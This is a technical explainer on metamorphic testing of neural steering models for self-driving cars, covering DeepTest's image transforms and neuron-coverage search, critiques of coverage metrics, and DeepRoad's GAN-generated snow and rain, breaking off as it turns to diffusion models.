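# Metamorphic testing of steering and perception models for autonomous driving

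## Testing a driving model without knowing the right answer

Metamorphic testing is a way to test software when nobody knows the correct output in advance. The tester runs the program on an original input and on an altered copy, then checks whether the two outputs are related as they should be. Since 2017 researchers have applied the method to neural networks that steer cars from camera images. They dim a road photograph, or add fog to it, and check whether the steering angle stays roughly the same. DeepTest (2017) and DeepRoad (2018) established this approach, and both reported thousands of errors in open-source steering models from a contest that Udacity, an online education company, ran in 2016.

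### The missing oracle

A test oracle is a tester's means of deciding whether a program's output is correct. For a steering model, the nearest thing to an oracle is a human driver. A dashboard camera films the road while the car logs the driver's steering angle, which becomes the label for each image. These labels are good enough for measuring a model's average error on a road that somebody has driven, but they don't exist for images that nobody recorded, such as the same road in fog. Somebody could drive the road again in fog, but *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) points out that recorded driving is expensive and slow to collect, and lacks variety.

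A label also records only what one driver did, which is not quite the right answer. In the Udacity recordings, Ul Haq and colleagues treat steering angles above 3 degrees as real bends and attribute smaller ones to the driver, who makes small movements even on straight roads. A model that held the wheel still on a straight road would disagree with the labels but still drive well. Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), who built DeepTest, point out that a scene usually has no single correct angle, because a car can safely tolerate small variations. They also doubt that correct behavior can be specified by hand, since that would mean recreating the logic of a human driver.

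### From the sine function to a foggy road

T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu proposed metamorphic testing, a way to test programs without an oracle, in a 1998 technical report of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues explain it in *DeepRoad* with the sine function. Suppose a programmer has written a sine routine and has one trusted test, that sin(π/2) is 1. The identities sin(−x) = −sin(x) and sin(x + 2π) = sin(x) hold for every input. Each can serve as a metamorphic relation, which links the output for an original input to the output for a transformed copy of it. The programmer can therefore derive two more tests from the trusted one, that sin(−π/2) should be −1 and that sin(5π/2) should be 1.

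The check is more useful for an input like 0.7316, whose sine the programmer doesn't know. The sine routine's outputs for 0.7316 and −0.7316 must still be equal and opposite. If they aren't, the programmer knows the routine has a bug without looking up the true value.

In general, for a program *p*, a change to the input $f_I$ and a matching change to the output $f_O$, the relation is

$$p(f_I(x)) = f_O(p(x)) \quad \text{for every input } x.$$

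With sin(−x) = −sin(x), both changes flip a sign. With sin(x + 2π) = sin(x), the input change adds 2π and the output change does nothing at all. Fog on a road image plays the part of the added 2π: the input is different and the output should not be. A relation like this, which requires the output to stay the same within some tolerance, is an invariance relation, and DeepTest and DeepRoad both rely on invariance relations. (The sign-flipping relation has a counterpart on the road too. Mirror the image left to right and the correct angle changes sign. In Towards Data Science's *CNN Model Comparison in Udacity’s Driving Simulator*, the developer of one of the contest models describes using this trick to make extra training images.)

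A single test then runs as follows, with invented numbers.

1. The tester takes a seed image, an ordinary road photograph, and runs the model on it. The model returns 2 degrees to the right.
2. A program adds fog to the photograph. The result is the transformed image. The lane, the bend and the other cars are all where they were.
3. The same model, with nothing in it altered, runs on the transformed image and returns 14 degrees to the right.
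4. The tester compares the difference, 12 degrees, with the tolerance, which is the largest difference that still counts as the same behavior.
5. If the tolerance is 10 degrees, the pair breaks the relation and the tester records a violation.

Zhang and colleagues compare the two outputs in this way. In DeepTest, Tian and colleagues compare the output for the transformed image with the seed image's human label, and allow an error proportional to the model's usual error. DeepTest therefore needs no labels beyond those that came with the seed images. Both methods are what Ul Haq and colleagues call offline testing, because the model's steering angle never moves a car. In online testing, the model steers a vehicle, usually a simulated one, so its mistakes change the images that come next.

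The analogy with sine is imperfect. A program that violates sin(x + 2π) = sin(x) has a bug, because the identity is a theorem. The expectation that a car should hold the same steering angle in fog is a judgment about driving, so a violation is only evidence that something may be wrong with the model.

Passing proves little in either case. A routine that returned 0 for every input would satisfy both sine relations, and a steering model that always returned 0 would pass every test in which two outputs have to agree. In *Self-Driving Car Steering Angle Prediction*, Oinar and Kim (2022) trained models on images shifted sideways by 30 to 60 pixels, and the models tended to predict an angle close to 0 for every frame. An invariance test therefore needs an ordinary accuracy score alongside it, which is a good reason to start with models that had already done well in a contest.

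### Camera image in, steering angle out

The steering models are neural networks. An image enters as a grid of pixel values and passes through layers of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of numbers from the previous layer, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the result on. During training, an algorithm gradually adjusts the weights to reduce the difference between the predicted angles and the labels. Nobody writes a rule about lane markings, so the code contains no such rule for a tester to inspect. Thorough testing is usually measured by the share of a program's branches that the tests have run, but for these models that measure gives testers very little information.

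Most of the models contain a convolutional neural network (CNN). In a CNN, a small block of weights, perhaps 3 by 3 or 5 by 5, slides across the image and computes the same weighted sum at every position, so an edge produces the same response wherever it lies. Early layers detect edges, deeper ones respond to whole objects such as other cars, and the last layer outputs the steering angle. Several contest teams borrowed from DAVE-2, a design NVIDIA published in 2016. It has a normalization layer, five convolutional layers and three fully connected layers, and it could steer a real car using a single front camera.

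A CNN that takes one frame at a time has no information about earlier frames, so it can't easily infer the car's speed. A recurrent neural network (RNN) has loops that carry results from earlier frames into the computation for the current one. The usual variant is long short-term memory (LSTM), which is designed to keep the training signal from vanishing or exploding over long sequences. Memory seems to help, since adding LSTM layers after a standard image network cut its error by about a quarter when Oinar and Kim trained models on the Udacity data. Fogging a single frame is a rather odd test for a model with memory, because the other frames in its memory are still clear. Zhang and colleagues state their relation for a whole stream of images and transform the entire data set.

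### The Udacity challenge

Udacity's second self-driving car challenge asked teams to predict the steering angle from camera images alone (Du, Guo and Simpson, 2019, *Self-Driving Car Steering Angle Prediction Based on Image Recognition*). Ul Haq and colleagues count 33,808 training images and 5,614 test images, taken from two separate videos at 20 frames per second, so the test video lasts less than five minutes. Oinar and Kim give 101,397 training frames, almost exactly three times as many, which fits a car with left, center and right cameras. The car drove along El Camino in both directions and around the block at Udacity's office.

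Accounts of the weather in the Udacity data differ. Oinar and Kim describe varied conditions, but Zhang and colleagues list every set they used as sunny, and Ul Haq and colleagues found only sunny images in the test set. Anyone who wanted rain, fog or snow on these roads had to add it artificially.

The leaderboard ranked teams by root mean square error (RMSE). With $\hat\theta_i$ as the model's angle for image *i*, $\theta_i$ as the human label and *n* as the number of images,

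$$\mathrm{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat\theta_i - \theta_i)^2}.$$

Mean squared error (MSE) is the same quantity without the square root. In DeepTest, Tian and colleagues list the contest scores as MSE, with 0.06 for both the Rambo and Chauffeur entries. Oinar and Kim give Rambo an RMSE of 0.056, and Ul Haq and colleagues cite a reported RMSE of 0.058 for Chauffeur. Both round to 0.06, so the figures in DeepTest's table are almost certainly RMSEs mislabeled as MSE. An MSE of 0.06 would mean an RMSE of about 0.24, about four times the reported values.

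The data set gives angles between −1 and 1. If 1 means 25 degrees, as Tian and colleagues take it to, an RMSE of 0.06 is about 1.5 degrees. Ul Haq and colleagues use the same scale but could find no other source for it. Udacity's driving simulator did use that scale, according to the article in Towards Data Science, but the simulator's data are a separate set.

The two groups tested five of the contest's models between them.

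| Model | Tested with | Input | Architecture | Challenge rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rambo | DeepTest | Differences between three consecutive frames | Three CNNs, merged in a final layer | 2nd |
| Chauffeur | DeepTest and DeepRoad | Features from the past 100 frames | CNN that extracts the features, then an LSTM | 3rd |
| Epoch | DeepTest | Single frame | One CNN | 6th |
| Autumn | DeepRoad | Optical flow | CNN with five convolutional and five fully connected layers | No number published; above Rwightman |
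| Rwightman | DeepRoad | Camera images; details not public | Not public | No number published; below Autumn and Chauffeur |

Autumn's input is optical flow, a map of how each part of the picture appears to move from one frame to the next. Rambo's preprocessing subtracts one frame from another. These steps affect what a given image change can do to each model. For example, adding the same amount of brightness to every pixel of every frame cancels out in Rambo's subtraction, except where pixels are already at their maximum.

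Researchers chose these models largely for convenience, and the winning entry, Komanda, is not among them. Tian and colleagues chose models written in Keras, the software library that their prototype supported, and Zhang and colleagues chose models whose trained weights were public. Epoch's weights were not public, so Tian and colleagues trained a copy from its developer's instructions. Even with public weights, two laboratories may not be testing quite the same program. Ul Haq and colleagues measured an RMSE of 0.092 for Chauffeur, against the reported 0.058, and attributed the difference to software versions.

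### The two tools

Yuchi Tian and Baishakhi Ray at the University of Virginia developed DeepTest with Kexin Pei and Suman Jana at Columbia University. Pei and Jana had already worked on DeepXplore (2017), which handles the missing oracle differently, by searching for images on which several similar networks disagree. That method requires several networks and would miss a mistake they all share, while DeepTest needs only one network. Earlier metamorphic tests of machine learning had dealt with classifiers, whose output is a category. Tian and colleagues wrote relations for a continuous output, the steering angle, and paired them with nine kinds of image change. They used neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that a set of inputs activates above a threshold, to guide the search for new test images. They also retrained one of the models on images DeepTest had generated.

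Mengshi Zhang and colleagues built DeepRoad, which, like DeepTest, compares a model's output on a road image with its output on an altered copy, but makes the copies differently. DeepTest's fog ignores distance, although real fog hides far objects more than near ones, and its rain is a group of lines drawn over the photograph. When a model goes wrong on such an image, Zhang and colleagues argue, it is hard to tell whether the model or the image is at fault. DeepRoad instead uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), an image generator trained against a second network that tries to tell its images from real ones. The GAN was trained on YouTube videos of heavy snow and hard rain, and it adds that weather to Udacity's images of sunny roads. Another component of DeepRoad, meant for use while the car is driving, compares incoming camera images with the training data and rejects those that are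 too unlike it.

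## Image changes written by hand, and how DeepTest combined them

DeepTest makes its test images with nine fixed operations, which Tian and colleagues sort into three groups. Brightness and contrast are linear changes, which recompute each pixel's value. Translation, scaling, shear and rotation are affine changes, which move pixels to new positions. Blur, fog and rain are convolutional changes, in which each new pixel depends on its neighbors. A programmer can write each operation once and apply it to any number of seed images with almost no further work. The drawback is that the operations don't depend on what the photograph shows, so a lane marking gets the same treatment as the sky.

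### Brightness and contrast

A color image stores three numbers from 0 to 255 for each pixel, one each for red, green and blue. DeepTest brightens an image by adding a constant to every number, and raises the contrast by multiplying every number by a constant. Tian and colleagues used constants from 10 to 100 in steps of 10 for brightness, and from 1.2 to 3.0 in steps of 0.2 for contrast. These settings can only brighten the image.

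Pixel values cannot exceed 255, so the software reduces any larger result to 255, which programmers call clipping. Suppose a gray scene has asphalt at 110, sunlit concrete at 190 and lane paint at 230.

| Change | Asphalt | Concrete | Lane paint |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 110 | 190 | 230 |
| Add 50 | 160 | 240 | 255 |
| Add 100 | 210 | 255 | 255 |
| Multiply by 1.2 | 132 | 228 | 255 |
| Multiply by 3.0 | 255 | 255 | 255 |

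Suppose lane paint has a pixel value of 230 and the concrete around it has a value of 190. Adding 50 raises the concrete to 240 but the paint only to 255, the maximum, so the gap between them shrinks from 40 to 15. Adding 100 raises both to 255, and no model could recover the lane line from those pixels. Multiplying by 3.0 turns every value of 85 or more white. At the top of both ranges, the test can therefore remove information that the model needs, while the invariance relation still requires the same steering angle.

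The smallest brightness increases may have no effect. Rambo's frame subtraction cancels uniform brightening, and Chauffeur's preprocessing does nearly the same. In the released code, ARiSE-Lab's *DeepTest*, that preprocessing includes histogram equalization, which spreads each frame's brightness values over the full range according to their rank. Adding the same amount, such as 10, to every pixel doesn't change the ranking, so unless some pixels clip, the network receives the original image apart from small rounding effects.

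### Shifts, stretches and rotations

An affine change leaves the colors alone and sends the pixel at position (x, y) to a new position (x′, y′). Straight lines stay straight. Six numbers in a matrix define the change:

$$\begin{pmatrix} x' \\ y' \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} m_{11} & m_{12} & m_{13} \\ m_{21} & m_{22} & m_{23} \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} x \\ y \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Tian and colleagues used these changes to imitate a camera that has moved or sits at a different angle. Translation adds a fixed distance to each coordinate. They shifted images by 10 to 100 pixels along both axes at once, so the scene always slid diagonally. Horizontal shear moves each row sideways in proportion to its height in the image, with factors from −1.0 to −0.1. At −1.0, the bottom row of Udacity's 640 × 480 pixel frames slides about 480 pixels relative to the top row, which is three quarters of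 the picture's width and seems unlikely to result from a camera fault.

For a rotation by an angle *q*, Tian and colleagues give the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} \cos q & -\sin q & 0 \\ \sin q & \cos q & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

with *q* from 3 to 30 degrees in steps of 3. Taken literally, this matrix turns the picture about the pixel at (0, 0), which is the top left corner. At 30 degrees the center of the frame would move from (320, 240) to about (157, 368), and much of the road would leave the picture. The released code rotates about the center instead, which puts nonzero terms in the third column. A point halfway up the right edge then moves vertically by 320 sin *q*, or 17 pixels at 3 degrees and 160 pixels at 30 degrees. The first could come from a loose camera mount. The second tilts the horizon so far that the right steering angle is no longer obvious, and Tian and colleagues left large rotations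 out when they counted errors.

Scaling multiplies the coordinates by a factor from 1.5 to 6. In the ARiSE-Lab code, this enlarges the whole image without cropping it. Chauffeur's preprocessing then resizes every input to 320 by 240 pixels, which nearly cancels the enlargement. This would explain why, in Tian and colleagues' measurements, scaling raised the median neuron coverage of Chauffeur's convolutional part by only 0.67%, while brightness, contrast, translation, shear and rotation raised it by between 67% and 134%.

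Epoch responded much more, with a rise of 93%, probably because its preprocessing removes the top 200 rows before resizing. This makes the scaling test on Epoch mostly a test of cropping. The crop leaves the lower 58% of an ordinary frame but the lower 79% of a frame twice the size, so Epoch receives the same road with more sky above it.

### Blur

Blurring is a convolution, the same sliding weighted sum that a CNN computes. In the simplest blur, a 3-by-3 average, all nine weights are 1/9. A vertical white line one pixel wide, with a pixel value of 230 on asphalt with a value of 110, becomes a band three pixels wide with a value of 150. The line is still there, but its contrast with the road has dropped from 120 to 40.

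DeepTest has ten blur settings of four kinds. Four are plain averages over blocks 3 to 6 pixels wide. Three are Gaussian blurs 3, 5 or 7 pixels wide, which give nearer pixels more weight. Two are median filters, 3 or 5 pixels wide, which take the middle value in the neighborhood and would erase the one-pixel line altogether. The last is a bilateral filter, which gives little weight to neighbors of a very different color and so smooths the road surface while keeping the edges of the markings sharp. (Strictly speaking, the median and bilateral filters aren't convolutions, since the result depends on more than a fixed set of weights.)

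The blur is fairly mild. Chauffeur and Epoch shrink each frame before using it, which discards much of the fine detail anyway. Blur raised Epoch's median coverage by 21%, the smallest rise among the seven changes that Tian and colleagues measured this way.

### Fog and rain

Fog and rain have no such list of settings. Tian and colleagues made both effects by combining filters in Adobe Photoshop, and they cite two online tutorials for photographers, one on adding "dramatic rain" and one on mist in landscapes. They concede that these exact images might never occur in nature, because the position of the sun and the size and angle of the raindrops vary too much.

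The more systematic fault is the one that Zhang and colleagues point out, that the fog ignores distance. Fog scatters light on its way from an object to the camera, so the share that arrives falls exponentially with distance. The fog also adds light of its own. The standard formula for a pixel is

$$I = J\,e^{-\beta d} + A\,(1 - e^{-\beta d}),$$

where *J* is the pixel's value on a clear day, *d* is the distance to the object in meters, *β* measures how thick the fog is and *A* is the brightness of the fog itself. With *β* = 0.03 per meter, $e^{-0.3}$, or 74%, of an object's light arrives from 10 meters away, and $e^{-3}$, or 5%, from 100 meters.

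Contrast shrinks by the same factor. On a clear day, lane paint with a brightness of 230 differs by 120 from asphalt with a brightness of 110. In this fog the difference is 89 at 10 meters and 6 at 100 meters, so the driver can still follow the nearest stretch of lane but can't see where it goes. Blending the photograph equally with a uniform gray layer reduces the difference to 60 everywhere, which is correct only for objects 23 meters away.

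In such an image, the nearby markings are fainter than they would be in real fog, so a model may fail on it but still manage in real fog. The distant bend is clearer than it would be, so a model that relies on the bend may pass too easily. Making the fog more realistic requires the distance to whatever each pixel shows, which an ordinary photograph doesn't record. Rain that consists only of streaks is also unrealistic, because real rain wets the road and darkens the sky.

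### Neuron coverage as a guide

Seven of the changes, all but fog and rain, take a simple numerical setting, and DeepTest tries ten settings for each, which gives 70 transformed images per seed image. Applying two different changes in a row gives 4,200 possibilities, and applying three gives 210,000. An experiment with single changes gave Tian and colleagues reason to try combinations. They applied the 70 single changes to 1,000 images and compared which neurons each change activated. In Chauffeur's convolutional part, two different changes to the same image typically shared less than half of the neurons they activated (a median Jaccard distance of 0.53, where 0 means identical sets and 1 means no overlap). In Chauffeur's LSTM, where each output also depends on earlier frames, the median distance was only 0.002.

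Nobody can run every combination, so Tian and colleagues used neuron coverage to identify promising ones. Pei and Jana had introduced this measure with DeepXplore, and it takes the place of the branch count in ordinary software testing. Tian and colleagues assume that inputs with similar coverage lead to similar behavior, so an image that activates new neurons is likely to produce untested behavior.

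To measure coverage, DeepTest runs the model on an image, rescales each neuron's output relative to the rest of its layer, and counts the neuron as activated if the result exceeds 0.2. A neuron in a convolutional layer produces a grid of outputs, one for each position in the image, which DeepTest averages. An LSTM neuron produces one output for each frame in its memory, and DeepTest counts each output as a separate neuron.

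The threshold of 0.2 has a large effect on the coverage percentages. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) measured the coverage of a DAVE-2 steering model on 100 Udacity frames. It was 78% with a threshold of 0, 13% with 0.2, and under 1% with 0.75. Tian and colleagues report using 0.2 in all their experiments, but the released search script uses 0.1 for Chauffeur's convolutional part, which would give higher coverage for the same images.

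The search itself is greedy, meaning that it accepts any immediate gain and never goes back on it.

1. Put the seed images on a stack and take the top one.
2. Pick two changes at random, with a random setting for each. If a change has recently worked on this image, use it as the first of the two.
3. Apply both changes and run the model on the result.
4. If the new image activates a neuron that no earlier image has activated, keep it as a test. Remember the two changes, and put the new image on the stack as a starting point for more.
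5. Otherwise count a failed attempt. After a set number of failures (ten in the released script), go on to the next image on the stack.

Successful images return to the stack, so changes accumulate. The search may rotate and blur a frame that it has already sheared and brightened. It does not use the steering angles, which Tian and colleagues checked afterwards. It therefore collects images that cause unusual neuron activity, whether or not they also cause bad steering.

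The released script differs from this description. Its loop seems to return to the parent image before each of the two changes, so a new image would have only one more change than its parent. The script also picks its settings from different ranges.

| Change | Ranges Tian and colleagues list | Ranges in the Chauffeur search script |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness, amount added | 10 to 100 | −21 to 20 |
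| Contrast, factor | 1.2 to 3.0 | 0.1 to 1.9 |
| Translation, pixels on both axes | 10 to 100 | −50 to 49 |
| Scaling, factor | 1.5 to 6 | 0.5 to 1.9 |
| Shear, factor | −1.0 to −0.1 | −0.5 to 0.4 |
| Rotation, degrees | 3 to 30 | −30 to 29 |
| Blur | Ten settings | The same ten |

The script's ranges are more sensible on the whole, since they include darker images and avoid the most extreme shears. But a contrast factor of 0.1 leaves an image nearly black, and the script can still rotate an image by 30 degrees.

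### How much coverage the search gained

Tian and colleagues started from 100 seed images and measured coverage on three sets of images. The first set contained only the seeds, and the second contained 7,000 images made by applying each of the 70 single changes to every seed. The third came from the guided search, which produced 254 images for Chauffeur, 221 for Epoch and 864 for Rambo.

| Network | Seed images | Single changes | Guided search | Rise from seeds to guided search |
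|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chauffeur, convolutional part | 46% | 75% | 88% | 90% |
| Epoch | 25% | 41% | 51% | 104% |
| Rambo, first network | 44% | 57% | 64% | 47% |
| Rambo, second network | 30% | 58% | 70% | 134% |
| Rambo, third network | 97% | 97% | 98% | 1.1% |

Tian and colleagues summarize the gain as around 100%. The five increases in the last column average 75%, or 94% without Rambo's third network, which had almost no room to improve.

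For Chauffeur, the guided search covered more neurons with 254 images than the single changes did with 7,000, which is convincing evidence that it finds new neurons efficiently. The comparison with the seeds is much weaker evidence, because adding images can never lower coverage, and any 254 extra images might have raised it. The seeds were also probably very similar. The Chauffeur script takes every tenth frame from one stretch of a recording, and at the Udacity camera's 20 frames per second, 100 such frames span about 50 seconds of driving. Tian and colleagues don't report how much coverage a few hundred ordinary frames from elsewhere on the road would have added.

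A later experiment suggests that the search doesn't need information about the neurons. In *Evaluation of T-Way Testing of DNNs in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues (2021) borrowed a method from conventional software testing that systematically covers pairs of options. For each seed image, they chose the changes that still gave a valid picture, then generated pairwise combinations of them without using the network. They compared these images with an equal number made by DeepTest's single changes, averaging over five random samples. The pairwise combinations reached higher coverage in 18 of 19 groups of images for Rambo and in all 19 for Chauffeur, though the margin was small in three of the Chauffeur groups.

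Chandrasekaran and colleagues left DeepTest's guided search out of the comparison because it doesn't guarantee valid images. The search may activate extra neurons with images that could never occur on a road, and such images can't show whether the model is correct. It is therefore still unknown whether the guided search would beat their pairs on coverage. They also scored both methods only by coverage, not by errors found, so their result is useful only if coverage itself is valuable.

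### Whether coverage tracks behavior

Tian and colleagues tested their assumption by measuring coverage for each image separately and comparing it with the model's steering angle. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, −1 when one reverses the other and 0 when they have no consistent relation. The correlation was −0.10 for Chauffeur, −0.11 for Rambo and 0.78 for Epoch, and all three values were statistically significant (p < 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶). Tian and colleagues concluded that coverage can be a good stand-in for the diversity of a model's behavior.

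That conclusion rests too heavily on the p-values. With enough images, even a tiny correlation will be statistically significant. A rank correlation of −0.10 accounts for about 1% of the variation in the rankings, so knowing an image's coverage barely helps predict the steering angle for Chauffeur and Rambo. The correlations for Chauffeur's parts also have opposite signs, at 0.28 for the convolutional part and −0.10 for the LSTM. Coverage also differed between left and right turns in all three models, but the difference was negligible for Chauffeur and Rambo and small for Epoch.

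Only Epoch supports the claim, and even there the correlation is between the steering angle and the number of active neurons, while the search rewards activating neurons that no earlier image has activated. None of these correlations measures whether the search finds images on which the model steers badly, which is what a tester wants. In *From Neuron Coverage to Steering Angle*, a study from Loyola University Maryland and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Toohey, Raunak and Binkley (2021) treat the value of coverage as a hypothesis. They applied realistic image changes to a trained driving network and examined the effect on both its coverage and its output.

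Harel-Canada and colleagues tested most directly whether higher coverage means more errors. They built 2,095 sets of 100 test images each for eight networks, including two DAVE-2 steering models run on Udacity frames. They made the images with adversarial attacks, which compute small pixel changes that push a network toward a wrong answer. To the attack they added a term that rewards even activity across a layer and so raises coverage. They varied the weight on this term to get image sets with different levels of coverage, whose errors they could compare. For the steering models, they divided the angles into 25 bands of 2 degrees and counted a prediction in the wrong band as an error.

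They reported 64 correlations across eight networks, two kinds of attack and four thresholds. Only two were both positive and strong, both from one small network that reads handwritten digits. Thirty-three were negative. For the first steering model, at DeepTest's threshold of 0.2, the correlations were −0.17 and −0.16. The attacks' average success rate also fell as the weight on coverage rose, from 65% with no weight to 35% with the heaviest. Images with higher coverage also tended to look less natural.

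These attacks are very different from shearing an image or adding fog, and spreading activity evenly across a layer isn't the same as DeepTest's search for images that activate new neurons. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making coverage the goal of a search, but they don't call it useless. Still, their results give little support to the assumption that higher coverage exposes more errors.

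Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, studied images changed in ways closer to DeepTest's. They repeated and extended a 2020 study by Yan and colleagues that had cast doubt on coverage. They used nine networks, none of which steers a car, and four image collections (handwritten digits, house numbers, small photographs of objects, and satellite pictures). But DeepHunter, the coverage-guided tool they studied, uses seven of DeepTest's nine changes, along with noise and small edits to individual pixels.

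Researchers collected altered images that a network misclassified and separated those that raised coverage from those that didn't. Then they retrained the network on each group. If coverage identifies the more valuable tests, retraining on the images that raised it should produce a better network. On eleven measures of quality, the p-values for the difference ran from 0.079 to 0.487, so none was significant. The results don't establish a benefit, though they don't exclude a modest one.

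Yang and colleagues also found that adversarial attacks caused more misclassifications than DeepHunter did (p < 0.001), but such attacks aim directly at the network's error, so this result counts less against DeepHunter. Retraining networks on the attack images lowered their accuracy on DeepHunter's images (p = 0.024). Shifts, blurs and rotations therefore seem to expose weaknesses that adversarial attacks miss, so they are worth keeping as tests. The evidence against neuron coverage concerns only how a tester should choose among these changes.

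Some later work on autonomous vehicles measures coverage of driving situations instead of coverage inside the network. *PhysCov* (2023) combines the vehicle's own state with the surroundings it could physically reach. *S3C Spatial Semantic Scene Coverage for Autonomous Vehicles* turns sensor data into a scene graph of the objects around the car and their relative positions. Under a measure like that, a brightened copy of a frame should add no coverage, because the cars and lanes are in the same places. The measure could help a tester choose more varied seed images than DeepTest's hundred frames, which came from one short stretch of road and probably varied little.

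## Weather produced by generative models

A filter that ignores distance, like DeepTest's for fog, is even less suited to snow, which changes the texture of the road and roadside trees. Zhang and colleagues therefore designed DeepRoad to learn the appearance of snow and rain from footage of real weather. DeepRoad uses UNIT, an existing method that learns to convert images between two collections without matching pairs. Such pairs are hard to collect because photographs taken at the same spot in sun and in snow would also need to match in traffic and camera position.

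### From a sunny frame to a snowy one

UNIT is based on the assumption that a sunny and a snowy photograph of the same scene share a description that includes the road, the trees and the other cars, but not the weather. This description is a list of numbers called the latent vector, and the set of all possible latent vectors is the shared latent space, *Z*. Zhang and colleagues describe UNIT as six neural networks, three for each kind of weather.

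| Network | For sunny images | For snowy images | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | $E_1$ | $E_2$ | Turns an image into a latent vector |
| Generator | $G_1$ | $G_2$ | Turns a latent vector into an image |
| Discriminator | $D_1$ | $D_2$ | Estimates whether an image is a real photograph or a generator's output |

After training, the conversion takes two steps.

1. The sunny encoder turns the seed image $x_1$ into a latent vector, $z = E_1(x_1)$.
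2. The snowy generator turns that vector into an image, $G_2(z)$.

The sunny network encodes the image and the snowy network decodes it, so the transformed image is $G_2(E_1(x_1))$. The discriminators are needed only during training. The procedure for rain is the same, with rainy footage in place of snowy footage.

### What the training enforces

Training adjusts the networks to reduce a loss, a number that measures how poorly they perform. UNIT's loss has three parts, each of which prevents a failure that the others would allow.

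The reconstruction loss requires an image to survive encoding and decoding within its own weather:

$$G_1(E_1(x_1)) \approx x_1, \qquad G_2(E_2(x_2)) \approx x_2.$$

The reconstruction loss forces the latent vector to keep enough information to redraw the scene. Zhang and colleagues call it the VAE loss because each encoder and its generator form a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. This loss does not test conversion between weather conditions, because a sunny image is rebuilt as a sunny image.

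The adversarial loss covers the conversion. If $D_2$ gives the probability that an image is a real snowy photograph, the standard form of this loss is

$$L_{GAN_2} = \mathbb{E}\big[\log D_2(x_2)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\log\big(1 - D_2(G_2(E_1(x_1)))\big)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the training images. Training adjusts $D_2$ to make this number large, which means telling real snow from generated snow. It adjusts $E_1$ and $G_2$ to make the same number small, so the generated images come to resemble the snowy collection. But they needn't resemble the seed image. A generator that returned one excellent snowy photograph for every input would do well on this loss and be useless for testing.

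The cycle-consistency loss rules that out. It converts the sunny frame to snow and back, and compares the result with the original:

$$G_1(E_2(G_2(E_1(x_1)))) \approx x_1.$$

A converter that turned every frame into the same snowy photograph would fail the cycle test, because the original frames could not be recovered from that photograph. A converter that left sunny frames unchanged would pass the test perfectly, but $D_2$ would easily classify its output as not snowy.

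The full objective adds up all three parts in both directions:

$$\min_{E_1,E_2,G_1,G_2}\ \max_{D_1,D_2}\ L_{CC_1} + L_{CC_2} + L_{VAE_1} + L_{VAE_2} + L_{GAN_1} + L_{GAN_2}.$$

None of these six terms measures where the lane markings are. The road tends to keep its shape because the snowy image has to contain enough information to rebuild the sunny one, but this constraint is fairly loose. A distant car covering 20 by 15 pixels takes up only 0.4% of a 320 by 240 frame, so losing it would add very little to an error averaged over the whole frame.

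### Snow and rain from YouTube

The sunny images came from the Udacity recordings. Zhang and colleagues took 1,000 frames of heavy snow from a YouTube video about 29 minutes long, and 1,000 frames of hard rain from another about 69 minutes long. They chose only videos longer than 20 minutes, to get more variety, and skipped consecutive frames that looked alike. They also removed by hand the rain frames that showed windshield wipers. They cropped and resized every image to 320 by 240 pixels.

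That is very little footage for learning what snow looks like. The snowy frames also show a different road from Udacity's, filmed with a different camera. The discriminator can use any of these differences to recognize a real snowy frame, so training may push the generator to copy them along with the weather. For instance, if the snowy road had fewer trees than El Camino, removing trees would make the output more convincing.

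Zhang and colleagues concede that the generated images may be missing semantic content such as trees or cars, and that this threatens the validity of the test. A missing tree probably doesn't matter for steering, but a missing car might if the driver in the seed image was steering around it.

They checked realism only by eye, so no measurement supports their claim that the images "can hardly be distinguished from genuine ones." They printed several converted frames beside real ones and noted that the generated rain is slightly blurred, as in the YouTube footage, and that one snowy frame has a suitably dark sky. They admitted that letting readers judge is not very objective. They considered the Inception Score, which rates generated images using an object-recognition network, but cited later work showing that it is a poor guide for comparing generators.

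DeepRoad also converts each frame separately. Successive frames are nearly identical, so their conversions will usually be similar, but the loss doesn't require a patch of snow to stay in the same place from one frame to the next. This matters for Chauffeur, whose memory spans 100 frames, and for Autumn, which uses optical flow. If the snow on the ground flickers, the optical flow will contain motion that no real road would produce, although some disturbance from falling snow would be realistic. Flicker might partly explain why Autumn broke DeepRoad's relation far more often than the other two models.

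### Fog with a density setting

DeepRoad does not let the tester choose how heavy the snow is. Pan, Ao and Fan addressed this problem for fog in 2021. Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, describe the 2021 method as a CycleGAN combined with techniques that control the fog's intensity and direction. CycleGAN resembles UNIT but has no shared latent space. One generator turns clear images directly into foggy ones and another does the reverse. A cycle-consistency loss trains them so that an image passed through both comes back close to the original.

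If the generator has a density setting, a tester can thicken the fog step by step on one seed image and record the density at which the steering angle exceeds the tolerance. A violation in light fog is much better evidence against the steering model than one in fog so thick that a person couldn't see the road.

*A Little Fog for a Large Turn* presents fog as a natural adversary of steering models and generates it with CycleGAN and DistanceGAN. It limits how much the fog can change an image by using perceptual similarity, a measure of how alike two images look. In *Depth-aware unpaired image-to-image translation for autonomous driving test scenario generation*, Shi, Zhao and colleagues (2025) use a two-branch GAN that accounts for depth, unlike DeepTest's fog filter.

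### Building an image out of noise

More recent work uses diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise in steps. Song, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, surveyed 91 studies and list diffusion models among the kinds of generator in use. During training, a program mixes each photograph $x_0$ with random noise $\varepsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon.$$

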